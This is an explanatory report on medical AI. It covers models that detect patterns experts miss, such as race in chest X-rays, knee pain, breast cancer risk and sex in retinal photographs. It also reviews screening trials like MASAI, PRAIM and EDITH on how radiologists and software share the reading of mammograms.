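A few disagreements between models and experts have revealed a pattern that people can name, and in two cases experts have begun to use what the model had learned. More often, researchers have shown that a model detects something experts miss but have not worked out what it is. A hospital can still act on such a prediction if it proves reliable. But a radiologist cannot look for a sign that nobody can describe, and such a sign is hard to tell from a shortcut.

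### Race in a chest X-ray

Judy Gichoya, Imon Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) reports an area under the ROC curve between 0.91 and 0.99.

The team ruled out several explanations but did not find the right one. Body mass index alone gave an area under the curve of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave 0.61. The networks still worked on X-rays that the team had filtered until people could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

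In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), William Lotter showed that technical features of an image, such as its contrast, affected which race a network predicted. Some of the signal therefore came from the hospital's equipment and settings rather than from the patient's body. The finding is useful mainly as a warning, because a network that can recognise race may use race as a shortcut when it is supposed to detect disease.

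### Pain that the grade leaves out

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on a scale of 0 to 4, which researchers developed in the 1950s by studying white British people. Black Americans report much more knee pain than white Americans with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make the same damage hurt more, or the grade may miss some of the damage. The cause affects treatment, since physiotherapy and surgery help only if it is inside the knee.

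Emma Pierson, Sendhil Mullainathan, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2021) investigated this by changing the label. They trained a network on X-rays from 2,877 people, mainly to predict the pain that each person reported in each knee. They tested it on 1,295 other people. Pain scores ran from 0 to 100, and Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The researchers then estimated how large the gap would be among patients whose knees looked equally bad, first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's score:

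| Comparing patients with | Racial gap in pain | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 10.6 points | |
| The same radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| The same network score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network also explained more of the gap between richer and poorer patients (32% versus 16%) and between patients with and without a college degree (30% versus 8%).

A network could produce this result without finding anything new in the knee. If it recognised race from the X-ray, as Gichoya's networks did, and predicted more pain for Black patients, the gap would still shrink. Two of the team's checks make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Within each racial group, the network still predicted pain better than the grade did. The team also trained a network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that they report more pain. That network still explained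 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much as the grade on average, so some of the signs may be more common, or easier to learn, in Black patients' knees.

The images might also contain traces of the clinic where they were taken. Other researchers later predicted beer drinking from X-rays in the same American study, so the images do carry information unrelated to cartilage. Pierson and colleagues trained the network on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each site in turn. On average, the network explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. Adjusting for site, age, sex, weight, drinking and several other factors together weakened the link between the network's score and pain by less than a fifth.

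Radiologists had graded 19 features of the X-rays, such as bony spurs and the narrowing of the joint. Controlling for all of them left the link between the network's predictions and pain as strong as before, so the network was not just putting new weights on familiar signs. To find out what else it used, Pierson and colleagues covered one small region of an X-ray at a time and recorded how much the predicted pain changed. The resulting map pointed to the joint itself, which is reassuring, but it showed only which regions affected the prediction, and the team could not say which features the network was using.

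The network's score accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, and the grade for 10%, so most of the variation remains unexplained. If surgeons judged severity by the score instead of the grade, 22% of Black patients' knees would qualify for replacement, up from 11%. It is unknown whether surgery would relieve pain in the additional knees, because surgeons have used the grade to choose whom to operate on, and it rates those knees as healthier.

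### A scan for women whom radiologists had cleared

Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm has offered magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to a random sample of women whom only a model flagged. MRI finds tumours that mammograms miss, but it costs far more, so few screening programmes can offer it to everyone. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that a program called AISmartDensity scored the mammograms of 59,354 women whom radiologists had cleared and rated 4,103 of them (6.9%) as very high risk. Of those invited, 1,315 agreed to join a trial, and a random draw decided who would be offered an MRI.

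Among the 559 women who had the scan, there were 36 cancers, or 64 per 1,000. An earlier Dutch trial, DENSE, found 16.5 per 1,000 scans when it offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, where tumours are harder to see on a mammogram. *Forskningsrapport* (Strand, 2026), a progress report by the Stockholm trial's leader, gives the difference as one cancer for every 15 women scanned instead of one for every 60. The exact ratio is uncertain because the trials had different volunteers in different countries. But the program was clearly measuring more than density, since only 682 of the 4,103 women it selected had extremely dense breasts. The other five in six would not have qualified under the Dutch rule.

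The main results appeared in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026. The researchers counted a failure of early detection when a woman had an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres, or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that over 27 months there were 26.1 failures per 1,000 women without the extra MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. That is about 17 women compared with three, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

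Every woman in both groups had a high score from the program, so the comparison measures the effect of MRI in such women. It does not show that the program chose them better than another method would have. To test that, the researchers would also have had to randomise women chosen another way, for example by breast density or by a radiologist's second look at the mammogram.

Indirect evidence suggests that the program identified high-risk women well. According to Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, the failure rate was just under 3 per 1,000 among the women it rated low risk, who were not part of the randomised comparison. That is about a ninth of the rate among high-risk women without an MRI. If the volunteers were typical, the small high-risk group would account for roughly four in ten of all failures after a clear mammogram.

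Doctors took biopsies from 71 of the 559 women scanned and found no cancer in 35 of them. The MRIs found 36 cancers but prevented only about 14 failures, so many of the 36 would presumably have been found while still small at the next mammogram, or would have caused no symptoms within 27 months. The trial probably counted tumours found by the extra MRI as early detections whatever their size, since about a quarter of them measured 17 millimetres or more. Longer follow-up is needed to learn whether fewer women die.

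The trial also does not establish what the program responded to. AISmartDensity combines the scores of three models. One estimates a healthy woman's risk of developing cancer within five years, another estimates how easily her tissue could hide a tumour, and the third looks for signs of an existing tumour. For 16 of the 36 cancers, the risk score or the hiding score was higher than the tumour-sign score. In such cases the program does not really contradict a radiologist who reports seeing no tumour, because its scores give reasons to doubt that a mammogram would show one.

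In hindsight, some of the mammograms showed faint suspicious signs. Salim and colleagues planned a study in which radiologists would reread the trial's mammograms. If the radiologists could then pick out the women with cancer, that would mean they had missed a pattern they already knew in the rush of screening. Otherwise, the program would be using something they have yet to learn.

### Left against right

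Researchers have got further with a different program, Mirai, which Adam Yala and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2021. Mirai estimates a woman's chance of developing breast cancer over the next one to five years from a mammogram. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports a concordance index of 0.76 to 0.81 in tests in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. This is roughly the chance that, of two women, Mirai gives the higher risk to the one who develops cancer sooner. Mirai was, however, "largely a black box", in the words of *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting risk?*

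Jon Donnelly, Luke Moffett and colleagues suspected that much of Mirai's signal came from differences between a woman's two breasts. For *AsymMirai* (2024), they kept the part of Mirai that turns an image into features, which are lists of numbers describing each small region. They replaced the rest with a simple comparison. The program flips the image of one breast so that it lines up with the other, then measures how far apart the two lists are at each place:

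difference = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … )

Here *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the gaps between corresponding features. If a region of the left breast has the features 3, 1 and 0 and its mirror region on the right has 0, 1 and 4, the gaps are 3, 0 and −4, and the difference is 5. The program finds the largest difference between the breasts in each of the two standard mammogram views and averages the two to get a risk score.

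On mammograms from 81,824 women, this left-right comparison gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 for cancer within one year, against 0.84 for Mirai. For cancer within five years, it gave 0.66 against Mirai's 0.71. Guessing scores 0.5, so the left-right difference alone gave about 85% of Mirai's advantage over guessing at one year and 76% at five years. The two programs' scores correlated at about 0.7, so they ranked many women differently.

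A radiologist can check this cue because AsymMirai marks where the breasts differ most. In 183 women, it marked the same place on successive mammograms. For these women, its area under the curve for predicting cancer within three years was 0.92, though the figure is uncertain because the group was so small.

Clinicians already recognised asymmetry between the breasts as a sign of risk, as *STA-Risk* (2025) points out, and subtle differences often appear before any visible tumour. *AsymMirai* showed how much of a successful model's accuracy this one sign could explain. But the program compares features calculated by Mirai's network, not simply the brightness of the two images, so a radiologist can see where the breasts differ without knowing which kind of difference matters.

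Naming the cue has helped engineers build on it. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) describes a program that follows the most asymmetrical place from one screening to the next. If the place has hardly moved, the program treats it as persistently abnormal and raises its estimate of the woman's risk. *Mammo-FM* (2025) describes a left-right comparison trained partly to imitate Mirai's predictions. Mammograms also contain information about risk beyond left-right differences. In *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026), a newer model did better than both Mirai and AsymMirai over all five periods in two collections of mammograms.

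### What judges respond to in a face

For *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan developed a way to get people to describe the cue a model uses. They studied judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial in a North Carolina county. A neural network given only the defendant's police photograph accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. Race, age and sex explained only part of this, as did traits that psychologists had already studied, such as how trustworthy a face looks.

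To find the rest, the economists used another network that generates realistic artificial faces. They changed a face little by little in whatever direction raised the predicted chance of jail, which gave them pairs of very similar faces with different predictions. They showed many of these pairs to volunteers and asked what distinguished the faces with the higher predicted chance. The answers suggested that those faces were less well groomed. The economists then repeated the process while keeping grooming constant, and volunteers noticed that fuller, heavier faces had a lower predicted chance of jail.

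New volunteers rated real police photographs for both qualities, and their ratings helped predict the judges' decisions. People who work in the criminal justice system did not seem to know about either pattern.

In this case the model was trained to predict the judges' own decisions, so it could reveal a habit of theirs but could not show that they had released the wrong people. The judges may not even have been responding to the face. A defendant who looks unkempt in the photograph may also be homeless, and the judge may have heard that in court. Testing whether appearance itself sways judges would take an experiment, such as giving randomly chosen defendants the chance to wash and change before the hearing.

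### Sex in a photograph of the eye

Ophthalmologists could not tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2018 Ryan Poplin, Avinash Varadarajan and colleagues at Google reported in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* that a network trained on photographs from 284,335 patients predicted sex with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97.

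Indu Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) trained a network that assesses small patches of the photograph separately and averages the results. It did about as well as one that processes the whole picture, so the cues must be local. Patches from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, mostly pointed to a man, and those from the macula, which provides sharp central vision, mostly pointed to a woman.

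In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruc and colleagues studied maps of the regions that influenced their own network's output and listed 14 ways in which men's and women's retinas might differ. Nine of the 14 held up on photographs that had played no part in forming the ideas, and five of those nine held up again on a further set. Men's eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and more branching points, vessels that covered more of one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc.

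The repeated testing protects against luck. If all 14 ideas were wrong and each had a 5% chance of passing a test anyway, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one passed the first round. Any given wrong idea would have only a one in 400 chance of passing both rounds.

The team then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, they could tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph no better than chance, and afterwards they did clearly better. They had learned to see a signal that only a network could detect before. Doctors don't need a retinal photograph to learn a patient's sex, and the researchers presented the study as a proof of concept. Sex was a good choice for this because it is almost always on record. When the outcome is pain or a cancer years later, each round of testing takes more patients and more time.

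### Lessons from a chess program

AlphaZero, a program built by Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, with wins, draws and losses as its only labels. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that the best human players lacked.

AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the numbers for a line of play that the program chose with those for a line it examined and rejected, and treated each consistent difference as a possible concept. They discarded most of these with two tests. A concept had to be teachable, which they checked by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and seeing whether it learned the idea. It also had to be new, meaning typical of AlphaZero's games but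 not of games between strong human players.

Four chess grandmasters tried to solve puzzles that illustrated these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new puzzles illustrating the same concepts. All four did better on the second set. The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles.

The grandmasters learned the concept from examples, without a definition, much as a trainee radiologist learns to recognise a suspicious shadow before she can say what makes it suspicious. So experts can learn a pattern from a machine even when nobody has put it into words. This is easier in chess than in medicine, because researchers can produce as many example positions as they like and a strong program can check an answer in seconds.

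### From a disagreement to a discovery

Taken together, these studies suggest a procedure with six steps:

1. Train the model on outcomes instead of expert labels.
2. Isolate the disagreement cases, such as knees that hurt badly but have a low grade, and check that the model predicts the outcome among them.
3. Rule out artefacts by testing the model at places it has not learned from and by allowing for age, equipment and anything else that could have left a trace.
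4. Make the cue visible, whether with a map, a simpler model or pairs of images that differ only in the cue.
5. Find out whether experts can learn to use the cue on new cases.
6. Test the cue prospectively, by acting on it for a random half of patients and comparing what happens to the two halves.

No case above completed all six. The table shows how far the researchers got with the later steps:

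| Signal | What people know of the cue | Did experts learn to use it? | Did a trial test acting on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race in X-rays | Partly image settings | No | No |
| Knee pain | Located in the joint, otherwise unknown | No | No |
| Cancer after a clear mammogram (AISmartDensity) | Three component scores, no named sign | No | Yes |
| Future breast cancer (Mirai) | Largely left-right difference | They already used a version of it | No |
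| Judges' decisions | Grooming and a full face | Volunteers could rate both | No |
| Sex in retinal photographs | Five differences in vessels and colour | Yes | No |
| AlphaZero's chess | Example positions | Yes | No, only puzzles |

The Stockholm trial skipped the fourth and fifth steps and still found a large benefit, so a cue does not need a name to help patients. But Salim and colleagues trained their program only on images from one manufacturer's mammography machines and say that it needs further testing on others. Because the cue has no name, radiologists cannot check whether it still appears on another machine's images, so each new type of machine will need its own study, with patients followed for years.

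The fourth step is easy to do badly. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, two experienced radiologists examined the regions that a program had marked on mammograms and recorded what they saw. This is a sensible way to look for a cue, but the radiologists knew which women had cancer, and this may have influenced what they saw. Delavari and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the differences on new photographs.

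People also decide what matters at several points in the procedure. Pierson and colleagues chose to predict patients' reports of pain, whereas earlier researchers had treated the radiologist's grade as the measure of disease and any pain it didn't explain as something else. Salim and colleagues set the threshold for very high risk to pick out about 8% of women, which is a judgement about how many MRIs are justified to find one more cancer.

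The model's output also does not show whether people should use a cue or guard against it. Left-right difference predicts cancer in the same statistical sense that grooming predicts jail. But doctors would want to look harder for left-right difference, whereas a court would want its judges to stop responding to grooming.

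## How should the work be divided between machine and expert?

Breast screening offers the best evidence, because hospitals have tested several ways of dividing the same job. In the most thoroughly tested method, software decides which scans need two radiologists and which need only one. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, this method found more cancers than having two radiologists read every scan, with 44% fewer readings. But in laboratory experiments, a person helped by a program often does worse than the program alone. The results depend heavily on when the expert sees the program's answer and what she is supposed to do with it.

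### Four arrangements

In double reading, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and if either finds something suspicious, a group discusses whether to recall the woman for more tests. Double reading still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of 70% to 72% in the German programme between 2011 and 2016.

Software can give each scan a risk score before anyone looks at it. Scans with low scores go to one radiologist and those with high scores go to two. The radiologists see the score, so it affects what they expect to find as well as how many of them read the scan.

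Software can also replace the second reader. One radiologist and the software assess the scan independently. If both clear it, the woman gets a normal result. If they disagree, other experts decide.

When used as a safety net, the software checks only the scans that an expert has cleared. If it rates one as highly suspicious, it alerts her and marks the area, and she can keep or change her answer. In a variant, the software acts as a third reader after two radiologists, and the scans it flags go to group discussion.

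Software can also be set to decide only the cases where it is confident. It calls scans that score below a lower threshold normal and those above an upper threshold suspicious, and leaves the rest to radiologists. This works only if the score reflects the program's uncertainty, and the multimodal models in the radiology exam were bad at recognising when they were unsure.

The table shows how many readings each arrangement needs, using the shares of scans from the Swedish and German studies described below and leaving out group discussions:

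| Arrangement | Who reads what | Radiologist readings per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | Two radiologists read everything | 2,000 |
| Sorting by risk | One radiologist reads 928 scans and two read the other 72 | 1,072 |
| Software as second reader | One radiologist reads everything | 1,000 |
| Safety net | Two radiologists read everything and reconsider about 9 scans | 2,009 |
| Answering only when confident | Two radiologists read the 433 scans that the software does not call normal | 866 |

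A Stockholm trial tested a program as a second reader by having it and radiologists read the same women's mammograms. One radiologist plus the program found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025).

### The Swedish trial

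*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial that tested sorting scans by risk. A computer randomly assigned each woman's scan to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI software, which gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, but radiologists were told to read each scan themselves before switching the marks on.

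| | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome, since a rise would have meant that dropping the second radiologist led to missed cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the arrangement met that criterion, but the observed difference could be due to chance.

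The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without it. Sensitivity was 338 out of 420 known cancers with the software and 262 out of 355 without it. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but the software group has 65 more. Screening found 76 more cancers in that group, but it had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 would presumably have turned up at a later screening or never caused symptoms, and some of the difference may be chance. If the software led to earlier diagnoses, the women in its group should have fewer cancers at their next screening.

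The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the software group had 58 more invasive tumours of 20 millimetres or less. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. These are the main worry for overdiagnosis, the detection of disease that would never have harmed the patient. Each group had three cases of the lowest-grade ductal kind, which is the least likely to become dangerous.

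Radiologists often overruled the software. They were told to recall women whose scans were in its highest-risk category, about 1% of the total, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues credit the freedom to overrule the software with keeping false alarms low, but the trial had no group in which the software decided alone, so we cannot tell how much overruling it helped or whether doing so sometimes missed a cancer.

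The trial also tested several changes at once, since the software set the number of readers, showed them a risk score and marked the images. Part of the gain may come from the score. Radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare, and the researchers hoped that a high score would make readers more alert and a low score would make them less likely to raise a false alarm. The results come from 16 radiologists using one program and one make of mammography machine in one region of Sweden, where women are screened every 18 to 24 months.

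### Germany and England

The German study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Its software combined a safety net with confident "normal" labels, but radiologists still read every scan. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. Recall rates were about the same.

The size of that gain depends on a statistical correction. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software, and some used it to get quickly through the scans labelled normal before switching to their old program for the rest, which put more of the cancers in the comparison group. Before correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it, a difference of about 8%. The researchers adjusted for who read each scan and whether the software had labelled it normal, and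 the result held up under several other methods. A randomised trial would not have needed the correction. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

More than half of the extra cancers were in situ. Detection of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern than in MASAI, and the study had not yet followed the women for long enough to count interval cancers.

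England began its own trial, EDITH, in November 2026. It is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). According to the trial's public register entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), each clinic day is randomly assigned to double reading, to software as second reader or to sorting by risk. In all three groups, at least one person reads every scan. In the sorting group, scans with a very high score always go to a further expert or panel for a decision, whereas in MASAI the two radiologists who read such a scan could clear it themselves.

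EDITH addresses some of MASAI's limits. It covers about 30 screening centres. *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper *The New Statesman*, says that four companies are supplying software. Near the end of the trial, the researchers will run the competing programs on the same mammograms. They will also record how long radiologists have been working and how many scans they read in a batch.

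The researchers will consider it worthwhile to detect one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. They set the recall limit with patient and public representatives, because a program cannot determine how many women it is acceptable to worry for the sake of an earlier diagnosis. English women are screened every three years, and enrolment runs until November 2028, so the full results on interval cancers are unlikely before late 2031. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

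### Why a good program may not help a good doctor

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues had 180 radiologists read old chest X-rays online, sometimes with a program's estimate of how likely each disease was and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The program alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists. Its estimates still did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, though the patient's history did. The estimates improved accuracy when the program was confident and reduced it when the program was uncertain.

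The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the answers they would have given if they had combined the two sources correctly, and found two errors. The radiologists gave the program's estimates too little weight compared with their own. They also treated those estimates as independent evidence, even though both sets of estimates were based on the same X-ray and often reflected the same features.

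Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist and a program each put one patient's chance at 40% after examining his X-ray. Each has multiplied the odds by six, from 1 to 9 to 6 to 9. If they responded to different signs, the odds should be multiplied by six again, to 36 to 9, or 80%. If they both responded to the same shadow, the program has added nothing and the right answer is still 40%.

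A radiologist who always treats the program as independent would estimate 80% in both situations. One who also gives its evidence only half the proper weight would estimate 62% in both, which is too low in the first and too high in the second. The two errors have opposite effects but don't cancel out, because she doesn't know which situation she is in. Teaching her to trust the program more would improve her estimates for patients in whom it has detected something new and worsen them for the others.

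Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to the program or to a radiologist, and few to a radiologist assisted by the program. This is a strong conclusion from an experiment in which the answers had no consequences for patients and a panel of radiologists decided the correct diagnoses, but it agrees with evidence from other fields.

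Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

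In one experiment in the collection, which involved sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In another, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. The combination probably did better on the birds because people who are good at a task are also better at noticing when the AI is wrong, while people who are poor at it replace some of the AI's correct answers with their own mistakes.

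The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before today's multimodal models, but a later trial produced the same pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, so they gained almost nothing from a model that scored 92% on its own.

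These findings are compatible with MASAI's success because the comparisons differ. MASAI compared radiologists who used software with radiologists who did not, and people in Vaccaro's collection also usually did better with software than without it. Nobody tested whether MASAI's software would have done better without the radiologists. The trial also used the software to decide how many radiologists would look at each scan, as well as to show them a number.

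### Trusting too little and too much

Radiologists in the Stockholm trial were about three times as likely to recall a woman flagged only by a colleague as one flagged only by the program, even though cancer was far more common among the women recalled after a flag from the program alone. But in other experiments, radiologists have made obvious errors by following a program's advice.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct but 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it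 was wrong.

A program can also mislead experts by failing to flag a cancer. Ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that nothing was there. The AI in both experiments was wrong far more often than one in clinical use, so the losses in practice are probably smaller.

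Experience may explain why radiologists trust a program too much in one setting and too little in another. A reader who has seen ten correct suggestions has reason to accept the eleventh. In screening, nearly all of a program's flags are false alarms, so a reader is usually right to dismiss one and may start dismissing the few that matter. Human advice can mislead doctors too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

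Training in AI does not reliably protect doctors from its bad advice. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who saw deliberately faulty advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who saw its unaltered advice. The order of work may matter more. In MASAI, radiologists read the scan before they saw the software's marks, and in PRAIM the software's safety-net alert appeared only after they had cleared the scan. This let them form their own opinion first, although in both studies they could already see the software's overall verdict on some scans.

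### Skills that go unused

Doctors who rely on a program may get worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It counted only colonoscopies done without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

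The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the software may not be the cause. The study had no group of doctors who never used it, so it can't rule out a change in the patients or in working conditions. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen steeply. Including those done with the software, it went from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas.

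Another figure from the study suggests other causes. With the software, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, about three percentage points below their rate before it arrived. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, similar software raised detection by 9 and 14 points. If the Polish doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the software should have made up for it, as it did for doctors elsewhere. But a three-point difference between groups of this size could be chance, so this is only a hint.

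Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured how well doctors perform without AI after getting used to it. So the Polish result remains an unconfirmed warning. A better test would randomly give half of the doctors the software for a year, then have everyone work without it.

Loss of skill could also distort trials that use the same doctors in both groups. MASAI's radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. If using the software had weakened their unaided reading, the double-reading group would have done worse, and the software would have looked better than it was. There is little sign of this, since double reading found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in its share of the first 80,000 women and 5.0 over the whole trial.

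### A machine changes the job

Fitts and his colleagues listed what people do better and what machines do better, and designers who use such a list give each task to whichever is better at it. Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticised this method in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that giving one of a person's tasks to a machine changes the rest of the person's work. The machine creates new tasks, such as working out what it is doing and when to doubt it, and people adapt to it in ways that nobody planned.

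In PRAIM, for example, the software was meant to help radiologists read every kind of scan, but it also gave them a list of only the scans labelled normal and could not enlarge all four views at once. Some radiologists therefore rushed through the normal scans in the new program and went back to the old one for the difficult scans, where the safety net could not alert them. A comparison of human and machine abilities would not have predicted this.

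Radiologists' work changes even if everyone uses the software as intended. In the German study, 6.2 women per 1,000 had cancer. If radiologists read only the scans that the software did not call normal, about 14 per 1,000 of their scans would show cancer. That might make them more alert, since people find more targets when targets are common. But an English radiologist who now reads 8,000 women's mammograms a year would read about 4,500 if the workload fell as much as it did in MASAI. That is below the required 5,000, so the programme would have to lower its minimum or employ fewer readers.

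The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever is too difficult to automate. The operator must also take over when the machine fails, which is when they most need the skills they no longer practise.

*A Rose by Any Other Name* (2002), by Robert Hoffman, Paul Feltovich, David Woods and others, proposes a different kind of list, the "un-Fitts list", which sets out what people and machines need from each other. Machines need people to keep them suited to the context and to correct them when the world changes. People need machines to keep them informed of events, help them check their perceptions and do their calculations.

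This is better advice for a designer, but it is hard to test because it doesn't predict which arrangement will work best. De Winter and Dodou defended the original list partly for its simplicity and generality, and the list did identify a human weakness at long, monotonous watching, which screening software helps with. A list of abilities can suggest an arrangement worth trying, but the arrangement still needs a trial, because the result also depends on details such as when the marks appear.

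### When a human check is worth its cost

A human check helps if the checker can tell when the program is wrong. Sánchez suggests that this explains why doctors gained from AI in mammography and colonoscopy but not with written cases. A mark on an image points to one place, which the doctor can check in a few seconds, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis, since none of the trials tested it.

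In the German study, the value of a check varied widely within one programme. In the group that used the software, it labelled 154,891 scans normal, and radiologists read them anyway. They recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. The software also checked the radiologists through its safety net, which prompted 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 2.7 recalls.

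Checking the normal scans also takes radiologists' time. At the study's average of 39 seconds, one radiologist would need about 1,700 hours to read 154,891 of them, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these scans, the software group would still have had a 16.7% higher detection rate than the comparison group, instead of 17.6%, and a 15% lower recall rate. They say this would cut the reading workload by 56.7%. But scans labelled normal are quick to read, so by their average times it would save about 43% of the hours.

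This calculation assumes that the software keeps working as it did during the study. A new type of mammography machine could make it miss more cancers, and a radiologist who reads one scan at a time would hardly notice. Sánchez describes an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals were using before anyone evaluated it independently. The alarm missed two-thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

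A hospital could guard against such failures by having radiologists read a random sample of the scans that the software clears. A 5% sample of the German scans, about 7,700, would normally contain about one cancer that radiologists could see. If the software began missing ten times as many cancers, the sample would contain about ten. Checking the sample would catch a serious failure with one-twentieth of the work of reading every cleared scan, though it would not help most of the women whose cancers the software had missed.

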